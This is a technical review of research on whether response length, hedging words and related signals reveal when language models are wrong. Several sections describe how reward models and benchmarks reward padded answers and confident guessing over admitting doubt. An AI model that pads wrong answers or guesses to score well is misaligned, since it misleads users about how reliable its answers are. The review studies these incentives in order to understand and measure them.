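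This experiment can't show what happens in full reasoning models. A trace of 1,000 characters is only a couple of hundred tokens, and the division might have more effect over a longer training run. Also, most of the larger models in the Apple study learned by imitating traces from DeepSeek-R1. If GRPO taught R1 to write long wrong answers, those models could have learned to do the same without being trained with GRPO themselves.

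Skywork-OR1's developers removed the division by length, but its wrong traces on TriviaQA still averaged 4,601 characters, compared with 2,666 for its right ones. For the chat model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the averages were 886 and 755. Devic and colleagues acknowledge that Skywork-OR1 could have inherited the difference, since its developers started from R1-Distill, one of the models that imitate R1.

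### People's preference for long answers

Many chat models also learn from human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. Reinforcement learning then trains the chat model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model has learned to give longer answers higher scores, the chat model will write longer answers.

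Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found in *A Long Way to Go* that this happened to a surprising degree. They trained Llama models with 7 billion parameters on three sets of preferences: human ratings of long answers (WebGPT), votes on a technical forum (Stack), and automatically generated preferences about conversations (RLCD). To separate length from other improvements, they sorted answers into groups by length, each 20 tokens wide, and measured how much the reward rose within each group:

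| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer preferred in the data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average length before training | 100 tokens | 203 tokens | 59 tokens |
| Average length after training | 230 tokens | 257 tokens | 94 tokens |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The data favored longer answers only slightly, but on WebGPT nearly all of the improvement in reward came from writing longer answers. Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. In simulated comparisons on WebGPT, the model trained with this formula beat the original model 56% of the time, and the one trained with the reward model beat it 58% of the time.

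The preference for length has since weakened or reversed in some reward models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. For each problem, they used a wrong answer (184 words on average), a concise right answer (171) and a padded right answer (477). A reward model that ignores padding should prefer the right answer to the wrong one equally often whether or not the right answer is padded. A model from 2023 picked the right answer more often when it was padded, while several newer ones picked it less often. Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to training data that developers selected to remove the preference for length.

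In these five models, the correlation between length and reward among answers to the same prompt averaged 0.10 in absolute value. In the reward models that Singhal and colleagues trained, it was 0.55 to 0.72. The prompts differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but the gap is large.

Human preference data still favors longer responses. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that preferred responses were consistently but only slightly longer than rejected ones. Some of this preference is reasonable, because a longer answer can be more complete. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work in which two methods of removing length bias made reward models less accurate overall and more than doubled their failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer response.

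### A larger reward for padding wrong answers

None of this explains why length should rise with doubt. In the invented scores below, reward model A gives the same bonus for padding every answer, while reward model B gives a bonus only for padding wrong ones:

| | Short answer | Padded answer | Gain from padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, right answer | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Model A, wrong answer | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
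| Model B, right answer | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Model B, wrong answer | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

If a reward model scores longer answers higher whether they are right or wrong, it trains a chat model to pad everything. If length raises the score only when the answer is wrong, training encourages the chat model to pad more when it is unsure, because those answers are more likely to be wrong. Real reward models might behave the second way if extra detail makes a wrong answer look better informed but adds nothing to an answer that is already good.

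Fein and colleagues came close to testing this, but they scored a padded right answer and not a padded wrong one. A second test would be to ask a chat model the same questions before and after preference training, and check whether length rises more steeply with uncertainty after training. Singhal and colleagues compared lengths before and after training but did not measure uncertainty.

Such tests also need to separate padding from useful content. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tests whether language models acting as judges can do this, by comparing an answer with a padded version and a complete answer with one that has been cut short. All five judges could recognize the complete answer, but three also favored padding, while Claude slightly preferred the unpadded version. For vague answers, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses one prompt to make an answer broad but shallow and another to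 turn it into a precise answer of about the same length.

Fein and colleagues directly tested one kind of longer answer, the hedged one, by comparing "The answer is …" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is …". All five reward models preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. When the right answer contained the hedge and the wrong one didn't, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

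Training with these reward models would therefore discourage a chat model from using extra words to admit doubt, but it might still encourage other additions, such as background information. If so, preference training would produce long answers that sound confident. Such answers would fit the "extra detail" form of verbosity in the Penn State study better than the ambiguous form.

### Benchmarks that reward guessing

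*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) argues that most benchmarks create a different incentive, which is to guess rather than admit ignorance. A typical benchmark gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so guessing scores better than abstaining whenever *p* is above zero.

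Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that only one gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit is minimal. Benchmark scores don't train a model directly, but developers use them to choose data, methods and models, so habits that raise scores tend to persist. Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 or 0 scores answers in the same way, and the model is trained directly on those scores.

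Two OpenAI models show how accuracy can hide the difference between guessing and abstaining. On SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions, they scored as follows:

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini scored higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gave almost four times as many wrong answers. When both models were told that only right answers would earn credit and that they should make their best guess, GPT-5-mini scored higher, with 21.8% to o4-mini's 20.2%.

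Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question and penalizing errors. If a wrong answer costs *L* points, guessing earns *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) on average, which is above zero only if

*p* > *L* / (1 + *L*)

With a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure. With a penalty of 3 points, it should answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

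One simple way to reduce errors is to have a model answer twice and abstain if the answers disagree. In a test with Gemini 3 Pro, this lowered accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. But it raised the score from 0.43 to 0.52 when each error carried a 1-point penalty.

### A guess, a list or a hedge

Kalai and colleagues consider only right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. They leave out hedged answers such as "I would guess …", so their argument doesn't directly say whether benchmarks encourage verbosity compensation. The same arithmetic can be applied to other answers. Suppose a model has to name the city where someone was born and gives Lyon a probability of 50%, Nice 30% and Lille 20%. Its average scores would be:

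| Answer | Grader requires one answer | Grader accepts lists | One answer required, errors cost 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Probably Lyon | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Lyon, Nice or Lille | 0 | 1 | −1 if graded wrong, 0 if graded as no answer |
| A city in France | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| I don't know | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most benchmarks require one answer, so they push a model towards a single guess. Hedging doesn't change the score if the grader ignores it, and a vague answer scores no higher than "I don't know". Listing several candidates is the best choice only when the grader accepts lists, as one based on recall does. The incentive that Kalai and colleagues describe therefore mostly works against verbosity compensation, because it encourages an unsure model to give a short, definite answer that may well be wrong.

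Unlike a general preference for length, however, grading errors could reward long answers more when the model is unsure. Kalai and colleagues note that language models acting as judges sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics. Suppose, for illustration, that a judge passes 5% of long wrong answers and no short ones. Writing at length then raises the average score by 0.05 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's probability of being right. A model that is 90% sure gains 0.005 points, while one that is 20% sure gains 0.04. The real effect depends on how much more often judges accept a wrong answer when it is long.

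## The same model with reasoning switched on and off

Devic and colleagues at Apple concluded that length becomes a useful confidence score only after reasoning training, but their reasoning models differed from their chat models in several ways at once. In a September 2026 study, Althoubi compared the same models with reasoning switched on and off. Alibaba's Qwen3 models can answer with or without a reasoning trace, depending on a setting in the prompt template.

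### One set of weights, two modes

Althoubi ran two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, with reasoning on and off. For each model, the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), prompt, sampling settings and grader were the same in both modes, so model size and training data can't explain a difference between them. Another researcher had tried this with a commercial model, but the provider accepted the reasoning setting and then ignored it.

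The study also includes two sizes of Olmo-3-Think, a reasoning model, and two of Google's Gemma-3, which Althoubi describes as having had no reasoning training. Counting each Qwen3 mode separately, that makes eight models. Each answered 1,171 problems eight times, for a total of 74,944 samples. The problems come from five benchmarks:

- MATH-500, AIME and AMC contain 673 competition mathematics problems with open-ended answers.
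- GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each.
- MMLU-Pro, as used here, has 300 exam questions with ten options each.

A program extracted the final number or option letter and checked it against the reference, so correct answers weren't penalized for length. However, the program marked a multiple-choice response wrong if it couldn't find a valid option. Such responses tended to be longer, which makes length look like a somewhat better predictor of wrong answers than it is for Gemma-3. The program found no valid option in about 7% of the smaller Gemma-3 model's responses on GPQA-Diamond.

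Switching reasoning on and off in the same model isolates the effect of writing a reasoning trace, but not the effect of reasoning training, because both modes use weights produced by that training. Turning reasoning off also doesn't stop a model from working through a problem. With reasoning off, Qwen3-8B still wrote an average of 1,200 tokens per MATH-500 problem, compared with 5,251 with reasoning on. A 1,200-token response to a question with a one-number answer almost certainly includes working steps.

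### Length predicts errors in both modes

On MATH-500, the total length of a response predicted errors well in all eight models:

| Model | Reasoning | Accuracy | AUROC of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | no | 90.1% | 0.929 |
| Olmo-3-Think-7B | yes | 95.9% | 0.897 |
| Gemma-3-12B | no | 85.9% | 0.893 |
| Qwen3-8B | on | 95.7% | 0.868 |
| Qwen3-32B | on | 95.9% | 0.865 |
| Olmo-3-Think-32B | yes | 96.2% | 0.857 |
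| Qwen3-32B | off | 86.1% | 0.854 |
| Qwen3-8B | off | 84.5% | 0.838 |

The AUROC averaged 0.872 for the reasoning models and 0.878 for the others. A Gemma-3 model had the highest value, so length can be a strong signal without a separate reasoning trace.

Before the analysis, Althoubi predicted in writing that length would be more informative with reasoning on, and later recorded that the prediction had failed. Yet length was more informative with reasoning on in both Qwen3 pairs, by 0.030 and 0.011, and these pairs are the better comparison because only the mode differs. Differences this small could easily be chance, and there is too little data to settle the question. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B gave only about 170 wrong answers in 4,000 attempts, and only 25 problems had two or more of them.

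### Open-ended mathematics and multiple choice

Length was much more informative on open-ended mathematics, where its AUROC ranged from 0.757 to 0.965, than on multiple choice, where it ranged from 0.521 to 0.798. Althoubi argues that this difference explains the disagreement with the Apple team, who tested mostly knowledge and multiple-choice questions, where response length varies little. If Althoubi is right, how informative length is depends more on answer format than on reasoning training.

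Lucky guesses are one reason format could matter. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share *K* of the questions and guesses on the rest, with a chance *c* of guessing right. Its accuracy is *a* = *K* + (1 − *K*)*c*. No confidence score can tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one, so the highest possible AUROC is

*K*/*a* + ½ (1 − *K*)*c*/*a*

Gemma-3-12B answered 38.6% of GPQA-Diamond questions correctly, not counting responses without a valid option. With four options, *c* is 0.25, which makes *K* about 0.18. More than half of its correct answers would be lucky guesses, and even a perfect score could reach only 0.735. But guessing can't be the whole explanation, because the ceiling on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options, was at least 0.98 for every model, while length never exceeded 0.798 on either multiple-choice benchmark.

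The Apple data are a better test of the format explanation, because two of the ten datasets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, ask for free answers. If format were decisive, length should work on those two even without reasoning training:

| | TriviaQA (free answer) | NonambigQA (free answer) | MMLU (multiple choice) | MedQA (multiple choice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, no reasoning training | 0.538 | 0.434 | 0.548 | 0.599 |
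| OpenThinker2-32B, reasoning training | 0.810 | 0.746 | 0.787 | 0.795 |

In the model without reasoning training, length was no more informative on free answers than on multiple choice, while in the reasoning model it was informative on both to about the same degree. The two models also differ in size, so the table doesn't prove that training made the difference, but it does show that a free-answer format isn't enough to make length informative. The effects of format and subject can't be separated in Althoubi's data, because every open-ended benchmark in the study is mathematics.

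Another explanation that fits both studies is that length is informative when a model adjusts the amount of working to the question. Mathematics problems need very different amounts of working, so almost any model that writes down its steps does this. Trivia questions need hardly any, but reasoning training may teach a model to try several candidate answers when it can't recall a fact. Researchers could test this explanation by giving models with and without reasoning training the same mathematics problems, both with and without answer options.

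### Length on unfamiliar benchmarks

The drop of between 0.079 and 0.220 in the AUROC of length on new benchmarks comes from comparing MATH-500, which Althoubi treated as familiar, with the other four benchmarks.

The drop may largely reflect the difference between the two kinds of question rather than unfamiliarity. Of the 671 problems in the other four benchmarks, 498 are multiple choice, and most of the 671 are not mathematics.

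The drops also give the Apple team some support. Subtracting them from the MATH-500 results gives an AUROC of 0.736 to 0.778 for the four reasoning models and 0.709 to 0.727 for the other four. So outside MATH-500, length was slightly more informative in every reasoning model than in any of the others. This is only suggestive, because the average gap is about 0.03 and the study's own tables differ by that much on the equivalent figures for agreement.

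A fixed length cut-off would transfer even worse than the ranking. Qwen3-8B with reasoning on averaged 16,058 tokens on AIME, three times as many as on MATH-500, yet 72% of its AIME answers were right. A cut-off chosen on MATH-500 would flag many of those correct answers.

*Performative Thinking?* trained small models on the steps that a search algorithm takes to solve mazes, so the number of steps gives an exact measure of each maze's difficulty. On unfamiliar mazes, the length of the models' traces only loosely matched the number of steps. Even on trivial mazes, the models often wrote far too much. *SELFDOUBT*, which proposes another way to detect doubtful answers, likewise describes trace length as inconsistent across models.

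### Weighting votes by confidence

A common way to improve accuracy is to have a model answer several times and return the most frequent answer. Giving more weight to answers with a sign of confidence, such as a shorter trace, might improve the vote. Althoubi compared six such signals, including length, and a combination of all six with a plain majority vote. The tests covered eight models and five benchmarks, for a total of 280 comparisons.

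None of the 280 tests showed a significant improvement after correction for multiple testing. Without the correction, five did, fewer than the 14 expected by chance.

The weights seldom changed the outcome. Suppose five of eight samples answer 12, three answer 15, and the weights range from 0.8 to 1.2. The answer 12 gets at least 4.0 votes and 15 gets at most 3.6, so 12 wins with any weights in that range. In the study, weighted and plain votes agreed 98.5% of the time. When they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. There were too few disagreements to rule out a benefit statistically, but any benefit must be tiny, since weighting raised accuracy on MATH-500 by an average of 0.15 percentage points.

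A score with an AUROC near 0.87 can be useless for voting because AUROC mostly compares answers to different questions, while a vote compares answers to the same question. If a model writes about 10,000 tokens on every attempt at a hard problem and 2,000 on every attempt at an easy one, length shows which problem is hard but not which of the eight attempts at a problem is right. The voting result is therefore not evidence against using length as a warning to check an answer.

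It also doesn't cover methods that discard answers. Hassid and colleagues found that a model's shortest trace was right more often than a random one, but a single random answer is easier to beat than a vote.

Combining the signals didn't help on unfamiliar problems either, where the combination predicted errors no better than agreement between samples alone. In Qwen3-8B, the weight on the final answer's probability changed sign with the mode, so a high probability counted in the answer's favor with reasoning off and against it with reasoning on. Althoubi reads this as the signal itself reversing, but a weight in a combined score also depends on the other five signals. In Qwen3-32B, the weight was negative in both modes.

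### Errors repeated on every sample

Voting and measures of disagreement both assume that a model's wrong answers vary. To test this, Althoubi calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem are identical:

*C* = Σ *n*ₐ(*n*ₐ − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1))

Here *n* is the number of wrong answers and *n*ₐ is the number that give a particular wrong answer *a*. If a model wrongly answers 15 three times and 18 twice, *C* is (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (5 × 4) = 0.4.

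*C* was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons (two model sizes on five benchmarks), with a median increase of 0.133. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so the remaining errors came from fewer and possibly harder problems. Among problems that both modes got wrong at least twice, *C* was still higher with reasoning on in all nine usable comparisons. Many of the individual differences could be due to chance, but their consistent direction is hard to explain by chance.

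Reasoning makes a model wrong less often, but its wrong answers are more alike, which makes them harder to correct by voting. On MATH-500, voting corrected about a quarter of the remaining errors in reasoning and non-reasoning models alike.

In the extreme case, a model gives the same wrong answer every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* measured how well semantic entropy, which scores disagreement in meaning between sampled answers, finds these errors. With Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, its AUROC was 0.882 for errors that varied between samples and 0.461 for errors that didn't. Repeated errors show no disagreement, while some correct answers show a little, so the errors look more certain than the correct answers and the AUROC falls below 0.5.

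Across nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied became much rarer with size, while repeated errors stayed about as frequent or became slightly more common. Repeated errors therefore make up a larger share of the errors in larger models.

A second model can help detect repeated errors, because different models seldom share them. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a repeated error. For Llama-3.1-8B, adding a second model's internal state to a trained error detector raised the detector's AUROC on repeated errors from 0.792 to 0.866.

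Length can be measured from a single response, so it doesn't depend on disagreement between samples. It might therefore help detect some errors that a model repeats across samples, but *Too Consistent to Detect* did not test length.

### Lengthening a trace while holding the answer fixed

In the October 2026 study by Braun and colleagues, the median reasoning trace for wrong answers was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median for right answers. But when a right and a wrong answer were paired at random, the right one had the longer trace about 31% of the time, so length is not a reliable way to tell whether a particular answer is wrong.

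Braun and colleagues then asked how much other uncertainty scores add to length. They sorted each model's responses on each benchmark into ten groups by length and calculated AUROC within each group. The table gives averages over three models and four benchmarks:

| Score | All responses | Responses of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.686 | 0.524 |
| TokUR (how much small random changes to the weights alter token probabilities) | 0.696 | 0.602 |
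| Semantic entropy | 0.678 | 0.660 |
| Average token entropy | 0.673 | 0.659 |
| U-Lens (the new method, which uses the model's internal state) | 0.711 | 0.692 |

The method pushes length's score towards 0.5, so its fall to 0.524 doesn't mean that length is uninformative. TokUR's fall is more revealing because it shows that much of TokUR's apparent performance came from length, as Althoubi also found for counts of hedging words. U-Lens kept nearly all of its advantage. But across all responses from Mistral's Magistral 1.1, length alone scored higher than U-Lens (0.678 vs. 0.657).

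Length matching still only compares responses whose length was not controlled. Braun and colleagues changed the length directly by filling Gemma 4's reasoning trace with counting. They used 24 short factual questions and checked at every length that the original answer remained the model's most probable one.

An invented example shows why the filler pushes uncertainty scores in opposite directions. Suppose an answer has four tokens with an entropy of 0.5 each, and the trace contains 20,000 counting tokens with an entropy of 0.001 each:

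| | Total entropy | Average entropy per token |
|---|---|---|
| Empty trace | 2 | 0.5 |
| 20,000 tokens of counting | 22 | 0.0011 |

The total suggests that the answer has become far less certain and the average suggests the opposite, although it is the same answer.

The experiment shows that a long trace doesn't have to change an answer. It can't rule out that real reasoning introduces errors as it gets longer, because the questions were easy and counting doesn't suggest other answers. A more demanding test would fill the trace with plausible but incorrect steps on questions the model sometimes gets wrong.

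Braun and colleagues also intervened on uncertainty. They calculated a direction in the model's internal state that separates words expressing doubt from words expressing certainty. Adding this direction while the model processed a question or wrote its trace could make it hesitate and lose confidence, even on simple questions. This is evidence that the internal state they call uncertainty can cause hesitant text. Comparing the lengths of traces and answers with and without the intervention would directly test whether uncertainty makes a model write more.

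### How uncertainty changes along a trace

Length reduces a whole trace to one number, and that number is available only when the model has finished. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, instead followed uncertainty from token to token. They used three measures:

- the entropy of the next-token probabilities
- *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of the chosen token, which is highest when *p* is 0.5
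- how strongly the chosen token's probability would respond to small changes in the model's weights

They applied each measure both to the next token and to the answer the model eventually gave, which produced six curves per trace. They then summarized each curve by its average level early, midway and late in the trace, its slope, and how closely it followed a straight line. A simple classifier learned to predict from these 30 numbers whether the answer was right. The table compares its AUROC with that of Self-Certainty, an existing score that measures how far a model's token probabilities are from an even spread:

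| Model | GSM8K, curves | GSM8K, Self-Certainty | ProntoQA, curves | ProntoQA, Self-Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.783 | 0.491 | 0.799 | 0.566 |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 0.758 | 0.566 | 0.550 | 0.549 |
| Qwen 2.5 (0.5B) | 0.807 | 0.689 | 0.519 | 0.565 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill (1.5B) | 0.786 | 0.703 | 0.672 | 0.615 |
| Qwen 3 (0.6B) | 0.727 | 0.728 | 0.657 | 0.611 |

The curves worked well on GSM8K's school mathematics but much less reliably on ProntoQA, a set of small logic problems. Qwen 2.5 had the best result, 0.807 on GSM8K, but its curves were almost useless on ProntoQA.

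Unlike length, the curves can be used to flag a doubtful attempt before the model finishes. With only the first 300 tokens, the best AUROC on GSM8K was 0.801. A system could stop the attempt at that point and start again. This would save the most tokens for models that write long traces, since 300 tokens may already be most of a chat model's solution to a school math problem.

Uncertainty was generally higher throughout wrong traces and fell less as they went on. The study's abstract says that uncertainty falls more steeply in correct traces, but its discussion links a steeper slope to wrong ones. The detailed results mostly support the abstract. In Llama 3.1, uncertainty followed a straight line more closely in correct traces than in wrong ones, while the reasoning models showed the opposite pattern.

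The main comparison doesn't include length, so it is unclear how much the curves add beyond length. The slope may itself partly reflect length. If entropy falls by 0.5 over 100 tokens in one trace and over 500 in another, the slope per token is five times as steep in the shorter trace.

The classifier also needs examples with known answers, and Grünefeld and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each model and dataset. Other trained detectors have transferred poorly. In tests by Braun and colleagues, several classifiers that use a model's internal state lost 10 to 22 points of AUROC on a new benchmark and ended at 0.60 to 0.69. Length alone, which requires no training, had averaged 0.686 on the same four benchmarks.

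## Hedging words as a sign of error

A reasoning trace with many words like "maybe" and "wait" seems less certain than one that goes straight to its answer. But as with forking tokens, the number of hedges may predict errors only because longer traces contain more of them.

### Counts, densities and adjusted counts

Researchers can measure hedging in three ways. A count is the number of hedges in a text, and a density is the count divided by the text's length. An adjusted count is the count minus the number expected for a text of that length, which researchers estimate by fitting a line to the hedge counts and lengths of many texts.

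Suppose one model's traces typically contain two hedges, plus two more for every 1,000 tokens:

| Trace | Length | Count | Density (per 1,000 tokens) | Expected count | Adjusted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 tokens | 5 | 5 | 4 | +1 |
| B | 4,000 tokens | 8 | 2 | 10 | −2 |
| C | 4,000 tokens | 12 | 3 | 10 | +2 |

Trace A looks the most certain by count and the least certain by density. After adjustment, C looks the least certain. Density overcorrects here, because a short trace with the expected number of hedges has 4 per 1,000 tokens, while a long one has 2.5.

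Althoubi compared all three measures for Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, using the mathematics problems in MATH-500. The AUROC was 0.807 for the hedge count, 0.611 for density, and 0.474 for the adjusted count, which is slightly worse than guessing. Althoubi concludes that hedge counts are a measure of length.

For this model and benchmark, counting hedges doesn't help predict whether an answer is wrong once its length is known. Hedges may still be related to doubt, because this adjustment for length, like the one Vashurin and colleagues proposed, can also remove part of the effect of doubt.

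The adjustment can also produce odd results when hedges are rare. For Gemma-3-12B, it lowered the AUROC from 0.467 to 0.148, probably because most responses had no hedges, rather than because wrong answers had far fewer than their length would predict. Suppose the line predicts one hedge for a short response and three for a long one. If neither contains any, their adjusted counts are −1 and −3, so the short response looks more doubtful. The score then ranks responses by length in reverse. Length had an AUROC of 0.893 for this model, so an exact reversal would give 0.107, which is close to 0.148.

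Althoubi's other evidence is that a combination of six signals gave hedges almost no weight. But in Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, length also got almost no weight (−0.015, compared with −0.029 for hedges), while agreement between samples got the most (1.018). This result therefore doesn't show that length is a better signal than hedges.

### Hedges in attempts at the same puzzle

Some studies find that hedging words occur at a higher rate in wrong answers. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) reports this for reasoning models, and *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) reports it for words such as "might" and "could". Question difficulty could also explain these differences.

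In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Wang (2026) reanalyzed published traces from open reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, and compared right and wrong attempts at the same puzzle, controlling for trace length and each model's usual hedge density.

On H-ARC, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule and draws the resulting grid, wrong traces contained 0.43 more hedges per 1,000 characters than right ones (coefficient −0.435, p = 0.0007). That is about 17 extra hedges in a trace of 40,000 characters.

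On Cortes, a set of yes/no problems about relations, the coefficient was larger (−0.817) but far less certain (p = 0.33). Each model made only five to eight errors, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.45 to +0.82, so hedges might matter a lot on such problems or not at all. Repetition was the clearer sign of failure on Cortes, with the share of repeated five-word sequences 7.4 percentage points higher in wrong traces than in correct ones.

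These results are compatible with Althoubi's, because wrong traces can contain more hedges on average and still overlap too much with correct ones to identify individual errors by their hedges. The tasks and the words counted also differ. Wang's list includes "wait" and "actually", which often mark a change of direction, so the H-ARC result may partly reflect how often failed attempts start again.

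Wang's control for difficulty is also incomplete. Each model attempted each puzzle once, so the analysis compares different models on the same puzzle, and a puzzle can be easy for one model and hard for another.

### People and models on the same puzzles

Wang mainly compared how long people's and models' attempts lasted. The H-ARC data include 4,091 human attempts at 400 puzzles. Puzzles that took people longer tended to produce longer model traces, although the rank correlations were modest (0.16 to 0.30).

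To compare attempts at the same puzzle, Wang fitted

log *t* = α + β*c* + β_LRM(*c* × *m*) + agent effect + puzzle effect

where *t* is time in seconds for people and trace length in tokens for models, *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *m* is 1 for models and 0 for people. The coefficient β_LRM shows how much the link between success and duration differs between models and people. Its value was −0.66 (95% interval −0.81 to −0.50). Since e^−0.66 is about 0.52, the ratio of right to wrong durations was roughly half as large in models as in people.

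When Wang fitted the two groups separately, people took about 27% longer on attempts they got right than on those they got wrong, while models' traces were about 31% longer when the answer was wrong. People seem to have given up on some puzzles early. They made a median of 16 edits to the grid in the fastest quarter of their failures, compared with 79 in the slowest quarter. Controlling for the number of edits halved the link between success and time, so people spent part of the extra time on successful attempts editing the grid.

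The pattern was similar on INTUIT, a set of questions about everyday physical and social situations, though the human result alone could be due to chance (p = 0.087). On Cortes, correct attempts were longer for both people and models when Wang analyzed each group separately. Only the joint analysis found a difference between the groups, and that finding depended on very few model errors.

A long trace therefore resembles human hesitation only in part. People and models both spend longer on harder problems, but on H-ARC, longer attempts at the same puzzle were more likely to succeed for people and more likely to fail for models. Wang's data can't show why, because they don't identify the participants, and the quick failures may come mainly from people who made less effort throughout. Time spent editing a grid also differs from the "um"s and pauses that psychologists count in speech.

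### Admissions of doubt in traces

Reasoning training makes models express doubt much more often. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, used GPT-4o to label 15,282 traces from 15 models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. One label recorded whether a trace expressed doubt, ambiguity or confusion. Depending on the benchmark, 25–85% of traces from reasoning models did, as did 4–28% of traces from comparison models. The researchers reported a three- to sevenfold increase.

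They measured the link with accuracy by what they call lift:

lift = *P*(correct | admission of doubt) − *P*(correct | no admission)

Traces that admitted uncertainty were correct less often than the rest, by 13.9 percentage points for text questions and 16.1 for questions with images. Differences of this size make an admission only a weak sign of error. If half of all traces contain an admission, and 51% of those are correct compared with 65% of the rest, using admissions to predict errors gives an AUROC of about 0.57.

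Length does not seem to explain the negative lift, because the overall pattern held among traces with similar word counts. Differences between questions explain more of it. Nyandwi and colleagues sampled eight traces for each of 250 mathematics problems from two versions of Qwen3-4B. In the reasoning version, traces with an admission were right about as often as other traces for the same problem (+0.6 points). In the ordinary chat version, they were right 9.4 points less often. Admissions by the reasoning version may therefore indicate that a problem is hard without indicating which attempts at it will fail.

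Nyandwi and colleagues distinguish admitting doubt from being well calibrated, which they define as expressing confidence that matches the strength of the reasoning. On text questions, traces labeled well calibrated were right 99.6% of the time, and the others 20.0%. That difference is probably inflated, because GPT-4o saw the correct answer while labeling, and a confident argument looks better founded when its conclusion is known to be right. The label for doubt depends more directly on the words in the trace, so this problem should affect it less.

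Nyandwi and colleagues also changed how much doubt a model expressed. They told the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B to express doubt at every step and to add caveats even when fairly confident:

| Benchmark | Traces admitting doubt, normal prompt | Traces admitting doubt, doubt prompt | Accuracy, normal prompt | Accuracy, doubt prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 55.0% | 97.6% | 84.8% | 80.2% |
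| MMLU-Pro (mathematics) | 60.2% | 94.4% | 58.4% | 46.3% |
| GPQA | 73.7% | 99.3% | 49.1% | 45.6% |

The fall on GPQA could be due to chance, but the other two falls are statistically significant. The prompt changed several things about the traces at once, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the doubtful words. It does show that prompting a model to write more of these words doesn't necessarily make it more careful. The words also become useless as a warning of error, since nearly every trace then contains them.

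Word lists can also match words that don't express doubt. *Smart Picks in the Dark* (2026) gives the example "x is positive but less than 1", in which "but" doesn't revise anything. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) examined the words that open sentences in the traces of three models and found that "wait" and "but" were about as common after a model had settled on its answer as before.

### Hedges weighed against checks

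A hedge may matter less if the model goes on to check the doubtful step. *SELFDOUBT* builds a score on this idea:

ratio = number of hedges / (number of checks + 1)

Checks are phrases such as "let me verify". A trace with six hedges has a ratio of 3 if it has one check and a ratio of 1 if it has five checks. Since models differ in vocabulary, the method builds separate word lists for each model from 90 of its traces, without using information about which answers were right. The full score standardizes the ratio and stated confidence, then adds them, much as Devic and colleagues did with trace length.

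The researchers tested it on seven models and three multiple-choice benchmarks. The average AUROCs were:

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Ratio plus stated confidence | 0.790 |
| Trace length plus stated confidence | 0.775 |
| Ratio alone | 0.751 |
| Stated confidence alone | 0.745 |
| Semantic entropy, from ten samples | 0.741 |
| Trace length alone | 0.696 |

The ratio did better than length alone, perhaps because long traces contain more checks as well as more hedges, so the ratio partly cancels the effect of length. But when stated confidence is also included, using the ratio instead of length adds only 0.014, which could be chance (p = 0.15). The results also vary a lot. For Qwen3-14B on one set of reasoning tasks, the ratio scored 0.746 and length 0.524, while for gpt-oss-20b on graduate-level science questions, length did better (0.767 compared with 0.721).

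About a quarter of the traces had no hedges, and 96.1% of the answers that followed them were right, compared with about 80% overall. Reviewers who checked the 54 errors in this group by hand found only eight clear mistakes and attributed the rest to faulty grading or ambiguous questions. Counting only those eight as errors would raise accuracy to 99.4%, but that figure is optimistic because the reviewers did not check for wrong answers that the grader had marked right.

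Length probably accounts for some of this result too. If hedges occurred at random, once per 1,000 tokens on average, 61% of 500-token traces would contain none, but only 5% of 3,000-token traces would. Selecting traces without hedges therefore favors short traces, which tend to come from easier questions.

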